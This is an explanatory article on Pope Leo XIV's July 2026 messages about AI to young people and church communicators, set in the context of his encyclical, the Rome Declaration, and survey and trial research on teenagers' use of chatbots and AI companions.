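# Pope Leo XIV's July 2026 messages on artificial intelligence, truth, human dignity and young people

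## The pope, Castel Gandolfo and the two messages of late July 2026

Pope Leo XIV discussed artificial intelligence (AI) in two messages in late July 2026. One was a video for young Catholics at the Halleluya Festival in Fortaleza, Brazil, which the Holy See, the central government of the Catholic Church, published on 26 July. In it, the pope advised young people to use social media and AI with moderation and discipline. The other was a letter to a seminar on church communication held in Santiago, Chile, on 27 and 28 July. Cardinal Pietro Parolin, the Secretary of State and the pope's chief deputy in governing the Holy See, signed it in the pope's name. In the letter, the pope asked communicators to safeguard human dignity and put every tool at the service of truth and the common good.

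The two audiences were quite different. Aleteia's *Leo XIV to young Catholics* (2026) describes the festival as an annual Catholic music event organised by the Shalom Catholic Community. The pope's video message to the festival is mostly about prayer and missionary zeal, with one sentence on AI. The Santiago seminar was entirely about AI. The organisers' notice, Pontificia Universidad Católica de Chile's *VII Seminario Internacional Comunicaciones de Iglesia* (2026), gives the theme as "the challenges of artificial intelligence" and lists among the speakers the city's cardinal archbishop, the university's rector (a civil engineer) and the Jesuit writer Antonio Spadaro.

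Leo XIV, born Robert Francis Prevost in Chicago, is the first pope from the United States. He worked for years as a missionary in Peru, and the cardinals elected him on 8 May 2025. Adibuah's *Why do popes issue papal documents and what are they?* traces the theme of AI in his papacy to his first address to the cardinals after the election.

### The stay at Castel Gandolfo

Castel Gandolfo is a small town on Lake Albano, southeast of Rome, where popes have had a country retreat for more than 400 years. Pope Francis never used its 17th-century palace in summer and turned the building into a museum. When Leo moved in on 5 July, he therefore became the first pope since 2012 to take a summer holiday in the palace (Cardiel, 2026, *Pope Leo XIV*). He suspended his audiences but kept the Angelus, the Sunday noon prayer at which the pope gives a short address. He planned to stay until 27 July, the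 day the seminar opened in Santiago.

The main dates run as follows.

- **5 July:** The pope moves to Castel Gandolfo.
- **8 July:** Parolin signs a message in the pope's name to the AI for Good summit in Geneva.
- **14 and 15 July:** Nobel laureates and other experts meet in the papal gardens at Castel Gandolfo to discuss AI and nuclear war.
- **16 July:** They sign a declaration in Rome.
- **22 July:** The Halleluya Festival opens in Fortaleza.
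- **26 July:** The festival ends, the Holy See publishes the Fortaleza message, and the pope gives his Angelus address in the town square of Castel Gandolfo.
- **27 July:** The pope's planned stay ends and the Santiago seminar opens.
- **28 July:** The seminar closes.

Neither message was a speech at Castel Gandolfo. The pope spoke there on 26 July, but the full text of Leo XIV's *Angelus* (2026) does not mention AI. He preached on the parables of the treasure and the pearl, then appealed for negotiations in the Holy Land and the wider Middle East, prayed for people facing wildfires in France and Spain, and greeted the town's peach festival. The nearest he came to technology was a remark that consumer culture keeps creating new needs to sell solutions that never satisfy.

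The Vatican's text of Leo XIV's *Video Message of the Holy Father* (2026) describes the pope as taking part "albeit from a distance" and gives no place or date of recording. He may have filmed the message at Castel Gandolfo, or in Rome before he left. The July bulletin of the Holy See Press Office (2026) lists eight papal video messages that month, three of them on the day before the Fortaleza one, including greetings to youth gatherings in Peru and Portugal.

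The same bulletin has no entry for the Santiago letter. English-language readers got its wording from a Vatican News report, which Davao Catholic Herald's *Pope Leo XIV* (2026) reprinted and CathNews (2026) carried on 29 July. The report names the addressee, Archbishop René Osvaldo Rebolledo Salinas, president of the Chilean bishops' conference, but quotes only two passages from the letter, whereas the Fortaleza text is available in full.

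### AI elsewhere in the pope's July

AI for Good, an annual United Nations conference on AI, ran from 7 to 10 July 2026. Leo XIV sent it a short message, *Introductory Message to the Video Presentation of the Encyclical Letter Magnifica Humanitas* (2026). Archbishop Ettore Balestrero, who represents the Holy See at the UN in Geneva, delivered it, according to Vatican City State's *Artificial Intelligence, Data and the Human Person* (2026). The message introduced the pope's new encyclical (a formal teaching letter) to diplomats and engineers, and assured them of the Holy See's "openness to dialogue". It mentions AI misuse only as one of the worries that led him to write the encyclical, and it asks the summit for no particular rule or policy. The headline of National Catholic Register's *Pope Leo XIV Tells UN* (2026), which has the pope telling the UN to confront AI misuse, is stronger than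 the text.

The following week, a much more political event, the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear War, gathered more than 200 people at Borgo Laudato Si', part of the papal gardens. Pugwash, an organising partner, wrote in *Global Nobel Laureates Assembly on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear War* (2026) that the meeting aimed to address the dangers that AI and nuclear weapons create together and to build public momentum for reducing them. *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* (Clarke, 2026) reports that staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind took part alongside laureates, weapons researchers and religious leaders. The organisers named the encyclical as their inspiration, as Adibuah (2026) reported on the opening day in *Pope's encyclical sparks Vatican summit on AI, nuclear disarmament*. The pope was staying in the same town,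 but the Holy See's bulletin lists no address by him to the meeting.

CADE's *Nobel laureates sign Rome Declaration on nuclear weapons and AI* (2026) reports that on 16 July the participants moved to Rome's Capitoline Hill, the seat of the city government, and signed what became known as the Rome Declaration. The text, Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026), is more specific than the papal messages. The signatories want a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command and launch systems, and say no automated system should ever make the final decision to launch. They want AI developers to publish the principles that guide their models and to be liable when the models depart from them. They oppose fully automated recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without human involvement, unless someone can monitor and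 halt it. They also ask governments and companies to make a coordinated slowdown of frontier AI possible through verification and outside evaluations.

The declaration was adopted by the seminar's participants and is not papal teaching. It borrows the phrase "unarmed and disarming peace", which the pope used on the day of his election. The signatories also went further than he had on pace. In the encyclical he defended "at times, a slower pace in adopting AI", meaning its adoption by societies, while they wrote about how fast the leading laboratories develop it. It is unclear whether the declaration will lead to anything. Clarke quotes Nikita Gryazin of the European Leadership Network, who called it a useful starting point whose value depends on governments turning its principles into rules. On 29 July, the day after the Santiago seminar closed, more than 1,300 AI developers and company leaders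 issued a separate appeal asking the US government to support international work on tools for pacing automated AI development.

### What authority the texts carry

Catholics do not owe every papal text the same response, and an encyclical is among the weightiest. It is a letter to the bishops and, through them, to all Catholics and often to everyone else. It belongs to the ordinary magisterium, the pope's everyday teaching authority, which is separate from the rare solemn definitions that Catholics hold to be infallible. An encyclical could therefore, in principle, contain errors, but Catholics may not treat it as one man's opinion. Parisi (2026), in *What exactly is an encyclical?*, quotes Pius XII, who wrote in 1950 that the contents of encyclicals in themselves demand assent.

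Video messages rank much lower. Adibuah's guide puts special messages in the same class as speeches and homilies, the most common kind of papal text, and treats the class as a sign of a pope's pastoral priorities. There is no fixed scale for ranking one greeting against another, but the Second Vatican Council, the assembly of bishops that met from 1962 to 1965, left a rule of thumb, which Parisi also quotes. It says that a pope's intention shows in the character of the document, how often he repeats a teaching, and his manner of speaking. The Fortaleza message carries little weight in its character and manner of speaking, because it is a festival greeting and the pope's verb is "advise". It would be hard to read a binding rule about screen time into that. The advice gets most of its weight from repetition, because he had already called for a "measured and vigilant approach" to AI in the encyclical.

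The Santiago message carries the pope's name and authority, but the Secretary of State, Parolin, signed it, and officials quite possibly drafted it. *Praedicate Evangelium* (Holy See Press Office, 2022), Pope Francis's law on the Vatican's offices, gives one section of Parolin's department, the papal secretariat, the task of drawing up and sending out documents that the pope entrusts to it. The Holy See uses this form of letter routinely. *Message of the Holy Father Leo XIV* (2025), to a Latin American congress on science and religion, also went out "on behalf of the Holy Father", and in July 2026 alone the Holy See used the form for the Geneva summit and for a saint's day in the Italian diocese of Lodi. Such letters tend to refer to the pope in the third person, as the Geneva one does throughout. It would be a mistake to dismiss the Santiago letter as Parolin's private view, or to weigh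 each adjective in it as if Leo had chosen it himself.

### *Magnifica Humanitas*

Both messages draw on *Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo XIV's first encyclical, which he signed on 15 May 2026 and presented ten days later. The title means "magnificent humanity", and the text runs to about 42,000 words in five chapters, according to Villanova University's *Pope Leo XIV Releases First Encyclical, “Magnifica Humanitas”* (2026). For the signing he chose the anniversary of *Rerum Novarum* ("Of New Things"), which Leo XIII issued on 15 May 1891 in response to the exploitation of workers in the Industrial Revolution. Leo XIII defended a fair wage, workers' associations, and private property with duties to society attached. Catholics regard his letter as the start of modern Catholic social teaching, and CAFOD's *Magnifica Humanitas explained* notes that the present pope took the name Leo to signal that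 he would continue that tradition. When he presented the new encyclical, he described AI as a transformation of similar size to industrialisation, "with perhaps even greater consequences" (*Address of the Holy Father Leo XIV*, 2026).

He says he wants to help people judge what AI is doing to human life and to keep human conscience in charge of it, and that he does not attempt a full treatment of the technology. He builds the argument on two stories from the Bible. At Babel a people with one language and one plan build a tower to make a name for themselves, and end up scattered. In the Book of Nehemiah the families of a ruined Jerusalem each rebuild a section of the wall. He argues that the choice is between those two ways of building, rather than between accepting and rejecting technology. He calls technology "never neutral" in practice because it takes on the character of those who design,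 fund, regulate and use it, who today are mostly private companies with more resources than many governments. He therefore calls for clear responsibility at every stage from design to use, for law and independent oversight, and for public debate about whose morality is built into the machines. He describes the whole programme as an effort to "disarm" AI, meaning to free it from the race for commercial and military dominance. Later chapters apply the same reasoning to truth, work, freedom and war.

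### What "artificial intelligence" covers

Leo writes in the encyclical that no single, comprehensive definition of AI is possible. He instead describes AI as systems that imitate certain functions of human intelligence, often working faster than people, and that adapt statistically to data and feedback. He adds that these systems have no body, experience or conscience and do not understand what they produce, though this is more a claim about minds than a way to tell which systems count as AI.

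Leo uses the term "artificial intelligence" broadly. In his message for the Church's World Communications Day, which the Holy See Press Office (2026) published in January, he writes that the "systems known as artificial intelligence" simulate human voices and faces, empathy and friendship, a description that covers chatbots and generated media. In the May address he discussed autonomous weapons and algorithms that can block access to healthcare or jobs. The encyclical covers all of these, along with the data centres that run large language models.

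The pope does not define AI in the Fortaleza message or in the two passages Vatican News quoted from the Santiago letter, so its meaning has to be inferred from context. In Fortaleza heCalls AI and social media tools and is speaking to festival-goers about their own habits, so he most naturally means the chatbots, image generators and feeds on a young person's phone. That reading largely excludes weapons and credit scoring. The readers of the Santiago letter produce the Church's own communications, so for them AI is also a tool they might use in publishing.

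## What the pope told young people, and what disciplined use means

The Halleluya Festival is a free open-air event in Fortaleza, on Brazil's north-east coast, where Catholic pop concerts alternate with Mass, adoration and confession. Its organiser, the Shalom Catholic Community, calls it "the Party that never ends" and has also held it in other Brazilian cities and abroad, including in Rome, Nazareth and Toulon. According to Diário do Nordeste's *Festival Halleluya reúne multidão em noite de fé e música* (2026), the five-day programme for 2026 had more than 40 musical acts, several of them singing priests. The organisers had enlarged the grounds, called the Cidade da Paz (City of Peace), from 60,000 to 90,000 square metres. The festival also collects donations, which in 2025 came to 1,215 bags of blood and almost 14 tonnes of food.

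Before Halleluya opened, Diário do Nordeste's *Halleluya 2026 terá reforço de frota e ônibus gratuitos* (2026) reported that the festival expected a million people. CHARIS, an international body for Catholic charismatic groups, gives a similar figure for 2024. These totals probably count visits rather than different people. For the record year of 2016, Papocult (2016) gives 1.08 million participants, which is the sum of the five daily counts, so anyone who came every night was counted five times. The busiest nights that year drew 300,000 people each, so between 300,000 and 1.08 million different people attended. The organisers planned to show the pope's video on Saturday 25 July 2026, a day before the Holy See published the text.

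### The message, paragraph by paragraph

Leo XIV opens with the good the festival has done, citing "confessions, conversions, and priestly and religious vocations". He then praises the enthusiasm of the young people he has met on his journeys and at the Jubilee of Youth, a gathering in Rome in the summer of 2025, and urges them never to lose their missionary zeal. He says many people still need to hear that Jesus answers their deepest longings, so his listeners should have the courage to proclaim that "a life without Christ is a life without grace".

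In the fourth paragraph, he warns that the enthusiasm may fade once everyone goes home. He offers prayer as the remedy, which takes constancy and perseverance. He repeats a line from Benedict XVI's first homily as pope, in 2005, that Christ takes nothing away and gives everything. He adds that in sport some people win and others lose, but with Christ "we always triumph", and he cites the saints as evidence.

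In the fifth paragraph he turns to a particular saint, Carlo Acutis, and through him to technology. In his one sentence on AI, he advises his listeners to use social media and AI well, "in a moderate and disciplined way", because these tools can plunge people into an unreal world where "the ephemeral, mere appearances and deception" displace true values and what really matters. In the closing paragraph he asks the Holy Spirit to make each of them a living stone in the "city of peace", which the crowd would have recognised as the name of the place where they were standing. He links it to the City of God of Saint Augustine, whose religious order the pope belongs to, and gives his blessing.

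The sentence on social media and AI accounts for 54 of the about 550 words in the Vatican's English text. It comes right after the advice to persevere in prayer, and "disciplined" seems to mean bringing the same perseverance to phone use, by deciding what matters and sticking to it once the excitement has gone. The pope's video that weekend for young people in northern Peru fits the same pattern. He asked them to be missionaries in their schools, universities, streets and fields, The Catholic Sun's *Pope Leo to youth* (2026) reports.

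The pope spoke in Portuguese, as The Catholic Register notes, and translators have disagreed about his verb. In the Vatican's English version, the tools "plunge" people into an unreal world, while Cardiel, reporting for EWTN News, uses "immerse", and Aleteia uses "project us into". "Immerse" is closer to what happens to someone over an evening of scrolling, because immersion can be gradual and a plunge is sudden. In all three versions, the tool carries the user into the unreal world. The headline on Cardiel's report, in which AI "can project 'an unreal world'", makes a different claim, that AI puts an illusion in front of people who stay where they are. The two adjectives vary much less in translation. The Vatican and The Catholic Register both print "moderate and disciplined", and the Austrian agency Kathpress uses the direct German equivalents. Kathpress' *Papst warnt Jugendliche vor Scheinwelten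 von Sozialen Medien und KI* treats the sentence as a warning about immoderate use, which is surely right, since the sentence doesn't tell anyone to stop using the tools.

### Carlo Acutis

Acutis was an Italian schoolboy who died of leukaemia in October 2006, aged 15. According to Christian Apostles' *St. Carlo Acutis*, he was born in London on 3 May 1991, while his parents were living there for work, and the family moved back to Italy that September. He taught himself to program and built a website cataloguing miracles that Catholics associate with the Eucharist, the consecrated bread and wine of the Mass. Leo canonised him on 7 September 2025, together with Pier Giorgio Frassati, a student and mountaineer from Turin who died in 1925. In a scholarly article on Acutis and digital media, Rosado notes his popular title of "Patron of the Internet" and treats online networks as a means of preserving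 tradition as well as a threat to it, which is more or less why the Church finds Acutis useful.

Leo had used Acutis to make this point before. In October 2025 he told university students in Rome that Acutis "did not become a slave to the internet" and used it skilfully for good, as reported in Catholic World Report's *Don't let the algorithm write your story* (2025). In *Christus Vivit*, his 2019 letter to young people, Pope Francis wrote that Acutis understood how advertising and social networks can lull people and hook them on consumption, yet used the same technology to spread the Gospel. His mother said Acutis also limited himself to an hour of video games a week.

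The pope used a biblical story to make the same point in his homily at the canonisation. In the text published by the Vatican (2025), he recalls that the young King Solomon had power, wealth and health, and therefore had to ask what he should do so as not to lose it all. Solomon concluded that he could find the answer only by asking God. A teenager with a smartphone is in a similar position, with abundant means and no instructions about what they are for. The Dicastery for Laity, Family and Life's *The Pope to young people* quotes the saying of Acutis that Leo chose for the occasion, "Not I, but God".

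Acutis is a limited guide to AI, however, because he died about two weeks after Facebook opened to the general public. He had web pages to look up and a games console he could switch off, but he never had a feed that adapted to him minute by minute, or a chatbot that kept track of his troubles and was available at any hour. His life is good evidence that a young person can use a new technology for a purpose he has chosen. We can learn much less from it about how hard that is when the technology has been tuned to hold his attention, and following his example may be harder for a 15-year-old in 2026 than it was for Carlo.

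### The argument in one sentence

The pope argues that social media and AI can carry their users into an unreal world, where passing things, appearances and deception take the place of true values. He concludes that people should use these tools well, with moderation and discipline.

The pope's case for disciplined use depends on the tools being able to do real good as well as harm. If they were only dangerous, the sensible advice would be to avoid them. His example of the good is Acutis, a young man who used the internet to bring people to the sacraments.

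Moderation is also the right response only if the danger grows with the amount of use, or with how carelessly people use the tools. This is plausible for "the ephemeral" and "mere appearances", since looking at other people's holiday photographs for an hour affects a person's sense of what matters less than doing so for five hours a day for a year. It is less plausible for deception. A single convincing fake can mislead someone who looks at a phone for ten minutes a day, and cutting that to five minutes would not protect them. That person needs good judgement about sources, which "use well" may include but "moderate" does not.

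He also doesn't distinguish between two kinds of tool that can detach people from reality in different ways. A feed shows its user a selected and polished view of other people. A chatbot involves no other person, and it can answer with confident falsehoods or with agreement and warmth. The first premise is a claim about what happens to actual users, so studies of young people have to settle how often it is true. The pope says only that this "can" happen, but he would hardly raise a mere possibility at a music festival, so he must think it happens fairly often.

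### What disciplined use is

The pope does not define the term, but his sentence suggests a definition. Using something "well" means using it for a good purpose, "moderate" implies a limit, and "disciplined" implies that the user keeps to the limit even when doing so is unpleasant. Disciplined use therefore means using a tool for a good purpose, within limits that one sets and keeps. Catholics have long called the general habit temperance, which the *Catechism of the Catholic Church* describes as the virtue that moderates the attraction of pleasures and gives balance in the use of created goods. Temperance allows pleasures such as wine in moderation.

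Disciplined use differs from abstinence, which the pope did not advise in Fortaleza. Abstinence removes the tool and most of the need for judgement. It can still serve discipline, as when someone gives up social media for Lent to return to it differently, and for some people it will be easier.

Legal age limits differ from self-discipline because someone else sets the limit. Since December 2025 Australia has required the main social media platforms to keep under-16s from holding accounts. A 15-year-old in Sydney may have no account because the platform is following the law, even if she has no self-discipline. When she turns 16, the legal limit ends and she has to set her own. Parental control falls between legal limits and self-discipline. Brazil's law on children online, in force since March 2026, requires under-16s' social media accounts to be linked to a parent's or guardian's. A parent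 who sets a time limit is exercising discipline on the child's behalf. That discipline becomes the child's own only if she comes to understand the reason for the limit and would keep to it without the controls.

French campaigners use "digital sobriety" (*sobriété numérique*) chiefly to mean reducing the energy and raw materials that digital technology consumes. Despite the similar name, this is mostly different from disciplined use. Someone could practise digital sobriety faithfully by keeping the same phone for six years and streaming in low resolution, and still spend every evening in the unreal world the pope describes.

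### His other advice to the young

Leo has given young audiences similar advice since the first months of his papacy, and the Fortaleza sentence is among the most general versions of it. The most concrete came on 21 November 2025, when he spoke by video link to the National Catholic Youth Conference in Indianapolis. He told the teenagers not to ask AI to do their homework, since it cannot give them real wisdom. He also told them to use AI in such a way that, if it disappeared tomorrow, they would still know how to think, create and act for themselves, and how to form real friendships. Filters and guidelines could help them, he said, but could not make their choices for them.

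The test is a better guide than "moderate" because it concerns what the user can still do afterwards and sets no limit on hours. In June 2026 the pope came closer to setting one. He built a video for a series of American summer conferences around Saint Francis of Assisi (Leone XIV, 2026, *Catechesi Santo Padre*), and in it he told young people where joy is not found. Exaudi (2026) quotes him listing "spending hours in front of a screen" and daily scanning of social media alongside drugs and alcohol abuse. His complaint there was about wasted time and hardly concerned AI. The previous October, he had complained to the students in Rome about where they directed their attention, urging them to look up at the sky and stop being "fixated" on their phones.

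He has kept to the theme since Fortaleza. In September AFP reported his warning against dependence on algorithms (Estado de Minas, *Papa faz alerta contra a dependência dos algoritmos*, 2026). In November he used his World Youth Day message to encourage young people facing loneliness, anxiety and the pressures of social media, and invited them to depend on Christ (Adibuah, *Papa Leão XIV pede que jovens abram espaço para Cristo na solidão*, 2026).

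Leo gives young people principles rather than a set of rules. Izquierdo Hübner (2026) points out in *Pope Leo and the Digital Missionaries* that Leo also prefers principles to specific solutions in *Magnifica Humanitas* when he deals with technology at home and in private life. The encyclical's "measured and vigilant approach" is as open-ended as the Fortaleza wording. Principles last longer than a rule about one app, which would be out of date within a year, but anyone who wants to follow them has to work out what they imply.

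### Three cases

The definition of disciplined AI use has to put purpose before quantity. A student who asks a chatbot to draft her essay might spend only twenty minutes on it, far less than she would have spent writing, but she misses the purpose of the essay, which is to learn to put an argument together. If she writes the draft herself and then spends two hours asking the chatbot for objections, she uses AI for six times as long and much better. This fits a worry the pope set out in his message for World Communications Day, where he criticised a "naively uncritical reliance" on AI, as reported on the US bishops' conference (USCCB) page *Let communication be conducted by real human beings, not AI, pope says*.

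A teenager who confides in a chatbot every night is a harder case. Perhaps he keeps it to a quarter of an hour, always after his homework, and feels calmer for it. He has a purpose and keeps to a limit, so he meets the bare definition of disciplined use. The pope would probably still worry, because of what he has told young people about friendship. At the Jubilee of Youth in August 2025, he urged a crowd of about a million to seek authentic relationships over fleeting online ones, according to USCCB's *Pope Leo urges youth to find hope, friendship in Christ*. The Indianapolis test also covers friendship, and it gives a clearer answer, which depends on how the boy uses the chatbot. Using it to work out how to tell his father something difficult will make him more able to confide in people when it is gone, but he will be alone then if it is the reason he no longer tells anyone anything.

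He may not be able to tell which of these he is doing, especially if he is unhappy. Disciplined use is a standard for ordinary life and not for emergencies, because people have to be well enough to set their own limits. A boy in real distress needs another person to notice, and telling him to be moderate would be poor advice, even cruel.

In the last case, a user opens a video app designed to keep her watching. She sets herself a limit of half an hour and regularly stays for two hours. By the definition this is undisciplined use, and she would agree. But unlike the student, she is dealing with a company that works against her limit and makes money from it. In the Portuguese text of the World Communications Day message carried by Opus Dei, the pope writes that algorithms designed to maximise engagement are profitable for the platforms, reward quick emotions, and penalise what takes longer,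 such as the effort to understand. If he is right, trying to keep to a limit inside the app is the form of discipline least likely to work. She would do better to turn off notifications, or to delete the app and look for the same thing somewhere duller, so disciplined use of the phone may require giving up one of its apps.

### Whether the advice puts the burden on children

That case leads to the main objection to the Fortaleza sentence. The companies have designers, data on how millions of people behave, and a strong commercial reason to keep their users watching, while a 14-year-old's self-control is only half developed. Telling her to be disciplined looks a lot like the gambling industry's advice to gamble responsibly. It blames the customer for a fault in the product, and a company could quote it in its own defence. The wording makes this worse, because the pope describes the tools as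 doing the plunging and doesn't mention who made them.

Part of the answer is that the pope was advising festival-goers, who would have had no use for a sermon on platform liability. The Church also counts adults well into their twenties as "young people," and advice about self-control is fair to them, so the objection has real force only for minors.

The rest of the answer is in what the pope has said to others. He came close to a direct reply in a July 2025 message to the AI for Good summit, signed by Cardinal Parolin, which said that responsibility for the ethical use of AI begins with those who develop, manage and oversee the systems, and that users share in it.

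He was more specific about children on 13 November 2025, at a Vatican conference on the dignity of minors in the age of AI. He said that children and adolescents are especially open to manipulation by algorithms that can steer their decisions and preferences, so parents and teachers need to understand how this works and have tools to monitor and guide what young people do online. He also said that governments and international bodies should write and enforce policy, including updated data protection law, but that policy would not be enough without patient, everyday education. He thus gave responsibility to adults and institutions rather than relying on children's self-control. He returned to the subject in 2026, discussing the weakness of state control in August and the protection of minors at UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, in September. The encyclical also demands law and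 independent oversight.

The charge is therefore wrong about the pope's teaching but partly right about the Fortaleza message. A teenager who heard only the video heard about her own share of the responsibility, and one more clause about the people who build these things would have corrected that. It might also have helped her to plan for an app designed to keep her using it after she means to stop. If she does not know about that design, she will probably conclude that she is weak.

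Calling responsibility "shared" also leaves open how the shares change when one party defaults. If a company ignores its duties, does the girl with the half-hour limit have to try harder, or is she less to blame when she fails? Catholic moral teaching offers a basis for an answer in the *Catechism*, which holds that habit, inordinate attachment and other psychological or social factors can diminish or even remove a person's responsibility for an act. On that principle, an app built to form a habit makes its user less culpable and its makers more so. The pope doesn't draw this conclusion in any of these texts, though it would fit them well.

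It would not make the advice wrong. A user who loses two hours through no fault of her own has still lost them, and laws and redesigned products take years to arrive, if they arrive. Until then, a limit she chooses for a reason she believes in is one of the few protections she controls. The younger she is, the more she will need an adult's help to keep it.

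## Whether AI and social media draw young people into an unreal world

American teenagers use AI chatbots mostly for practical things. McClain, Anderson and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,458 people aged 13 to 17 for the Pew Research Center in autumn 2025, and reported in *How Teens Use and View AI* that 64% used chatbots and about three in ten did so every day. More than half had used one to look something up (57%) or to get help with schoolwork (54%). Far fewer had used one for casual conversation (16%) or for emotional support and advice (12%).

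Common Sense Media, a non-profit that campaigns on children's online safety, surveyed 1,204 Americans for *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026). It found that 58% of those aged 9 to 12 had used a chatbot by March 2026, although most popular chatbots set a minimum age of 13. *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* (2026) puts the figure at 64% for British children aged 9 to 17.

Estimates of how many teenagers use AI companions, meaning chatbots that people use as a friend, partner or confidant, depend heavily on the definition. In the survey behind Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025), 72% of teenagers had tried one, 52% used one at least a few times a month and 13% used one daily, according to CSBA's *Report explains how and why teens are using AI companions*. These figures are hard to reconcile with Pew's 16% for casual conversation. Common Sense Media's survey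 counted general assistants such as ChatGPT when teenagers used them as "digital friends", according to Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025), and this probably accounts for a good part of the gap. In Pew's survey, only 9% of teenagers used Character.AI, the best-known service built for companionship, according to Ben's Bites' *A survey of 1,458 US teens*.

Chatbots also take up much less of the day than other screens do, and most of young people's screen time still goes to video. Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026), the newest of these surveys, puts a typical American teenager's entertainment screen time at about eight hours a day. Those who had used AI the day before had spent about an hour on it. Only 11% of teenage users said they enjoyed it "a lot". Asked which platform they could not live without, 4% of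 young people chose ChatGPT, while 32% of teenagers chose YouTube.

None of this shows whether anyone has lost touch with reality. The pope's sentence in the Fortaleza message contains several factual claims that researchers can test separately, including that simulated relationships displace real ones and that synthetic content deceives young people. In proposing his remedy, he also assumes that moderation helps. The worry that AI weakens learning comes from his advice in Indianapolis about homework, but it is relevant here because schoolwork is one of teenagers' main uses of AI.

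### Whether simulated relationships displace real ones

Lonely children use AI more than others do. In Common Sense Media's March survey, 54% of daily users said they felt lonely at least some of the time, against 33% of those who used AI less than once a month or never. The Jed Foundation, an American suicide-prevention charity, surveyed more than 5,500 students and found that those who turned to AI in distress reported worse mental health and more past suicidal thoughts and attempts. Loneliness may lead young people to use chatbots, or chatbot use may make them lonely. In OPB's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026), Kayla Anderson, the charity's head of research, told NPR that her data could not separate the two explanations. The psychologist Anne Maheux said in the same report that preliminary work by other researchers suggests that both happen.

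Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, tracked more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. When they measured loneliness with a single question about emotional isolation, more social chatbot use predicted more loneliness later. When they used a broader measure of social connection, feeling less connected predicted more chatbot use later, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a later loss of connection.

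*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) looked at heavier users. The researchers surveyed 1,182 people on Character.AI, where users talk to invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about 12 months later. Those who had kept up intense or intimate use spent less time with other people in person and had lower well-being. This is consistent with chatbots displacing time with people, but the researchers measured both in the same follow-up survey, so they cannot tell which changed first. Nearly two-thirds of the original participants were also missing from that survey.

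*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on the effects of AI use, conducted in the summer of 2026. Researchers randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked for cheating. The two-week group became less lonely than the one-day group, saw more people in person and felt better supported. They worked about as many hours as the others, and their mood did not measurably change.

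The fall in loneliness was small, about a tenth of a standard deviation, which would move a person of average loneliness from the 50th percentile to about the 46th. The result also calls for caution because the participants knew which group they were in and reported their own feelings. A quarter of the one-day group dropped out before the final survey, compared with 14% of the other group. The researchers recruited only people who would give up AI for $40 a week, which probably left out those most attached to it.

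About 84% of the participants in this trial used ChatGPT mainly to get things done, and relationships or personal reflection made up about 3% of the topics in the conversations the researchers collected. Some of those who gave it up said they had started asking relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas. So people may lose real contact without entering a simulated relationship, because they no longer need to ask anyone for small favours. This process is much more ordinary than the pope's description of users carried off into an illusion, but a teenager who gets all her homework help from a machine could go through it too.

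Trials of chatbots as friends have had less clear results. Researchers at the University of British Columbia assigned 296 first-semester students to text a fellow student they did not know, chat with a supportive AI "friend" called Sam, or write one sentence in a journal, every day for two weeks. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that only the students who texted a person became less lonely. Chatting with Sam improved mood more than journaling did, but had no more effect on loneliness. The researchers stressed that they had not shown that chatbots make anyone lonelier. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a 21-day trial in which 183 people either talked to an AI companion or played word games. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or human relationships, and the word games were more habit-forming.

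Some evidence also favours AI companions. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas et al., 2026) found that people felt less lonely straight after using one, by about as much as after talking to another person, and that this relief recurred over a week of use. This is compatible with the Canadian result if a chatbot relieves loneliness briefly but leaves longer-term loneliness roughly unchanged. The Jed Foundation's *Youth Mental Health in the AI Era* describes a similar pattern among young people who took mental health worries to AI. Short-term relief was common but did not reliably last, and experiences were worse when AI replaced care from people.

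### Character.AI and the design of companions

People who argue that AI companions are dangerous usually cite Character.AI. After families filed lawsuits alleging links between the platform and teenage suicides, the company banned open-ended chat for minors in November 2025, according to a presentation by Michael Robb, a co-author of the 2025 companion survey. The company announced its bankruptcy in October 2026, and in December a buyer won the platform at auction.

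These events cannot show how companions affect the average teenager. A lawsuit alleges a cause without establishing it, companies go bankrupt for many reasons, and about nine in ten American teenagers did not use the service. The case does offer evidence about the product. The company let minors hold unlimited, intimate conversations with a character that was always available, and then decided that it should not. Its response was much closer to an age limit than to disciplined use, because it took the feature away from minors instead of asking them to use it in moderation.

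Experiments can show whether this kind of design changes how people behave. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) altered the internal activity of an open language model to produce five versions, ranging from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. On 100-point scales, people with the relationship-seeking versions were 6 points sadder when conversations ended and felt 10 points more understood. They rated these versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first session, but the difference had shrunk to 4 points by the twentieth. The study found no measurable improvement in psychological or social health after the month of conversations.

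Because participants were randomly assigned to different versions, the design must have caused the extra attachment. This doesn't establish that attachment of that size is harmful, and the participants were adults in a supervised study. The researchers also found that moderately warm models produced the most attachment, more than the very warm ones, and that the typical model released in 2025 was already on the warm side. Young users of ordinary assistants may therefore encounter some of the same warmth, which is a good reason to look beyond the few services marketed as companions.

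### Whether AI use weakens learning

Surveys are a poor guide to whether AI harms learning, because struggling students use it more. In Common Sense Media's March survey, 56% of children who had trouble staying focused on school assignments used AI for schoolwork at least weekly, against 45% of the rest. If weekly users get worse marks, AI may not be the cause. Common Sense Media's *Teens Who Use AI for Schoolwork Are Handing Off Critical Thinking* (2026) reports that 70% of American teenagers use AI for schoolwork, and that nearly two-thirds of those, or a little under half of all teenagers, use it in ways that let it do the thinking for them. The researchers asked students what they did but did not test what they had learned.

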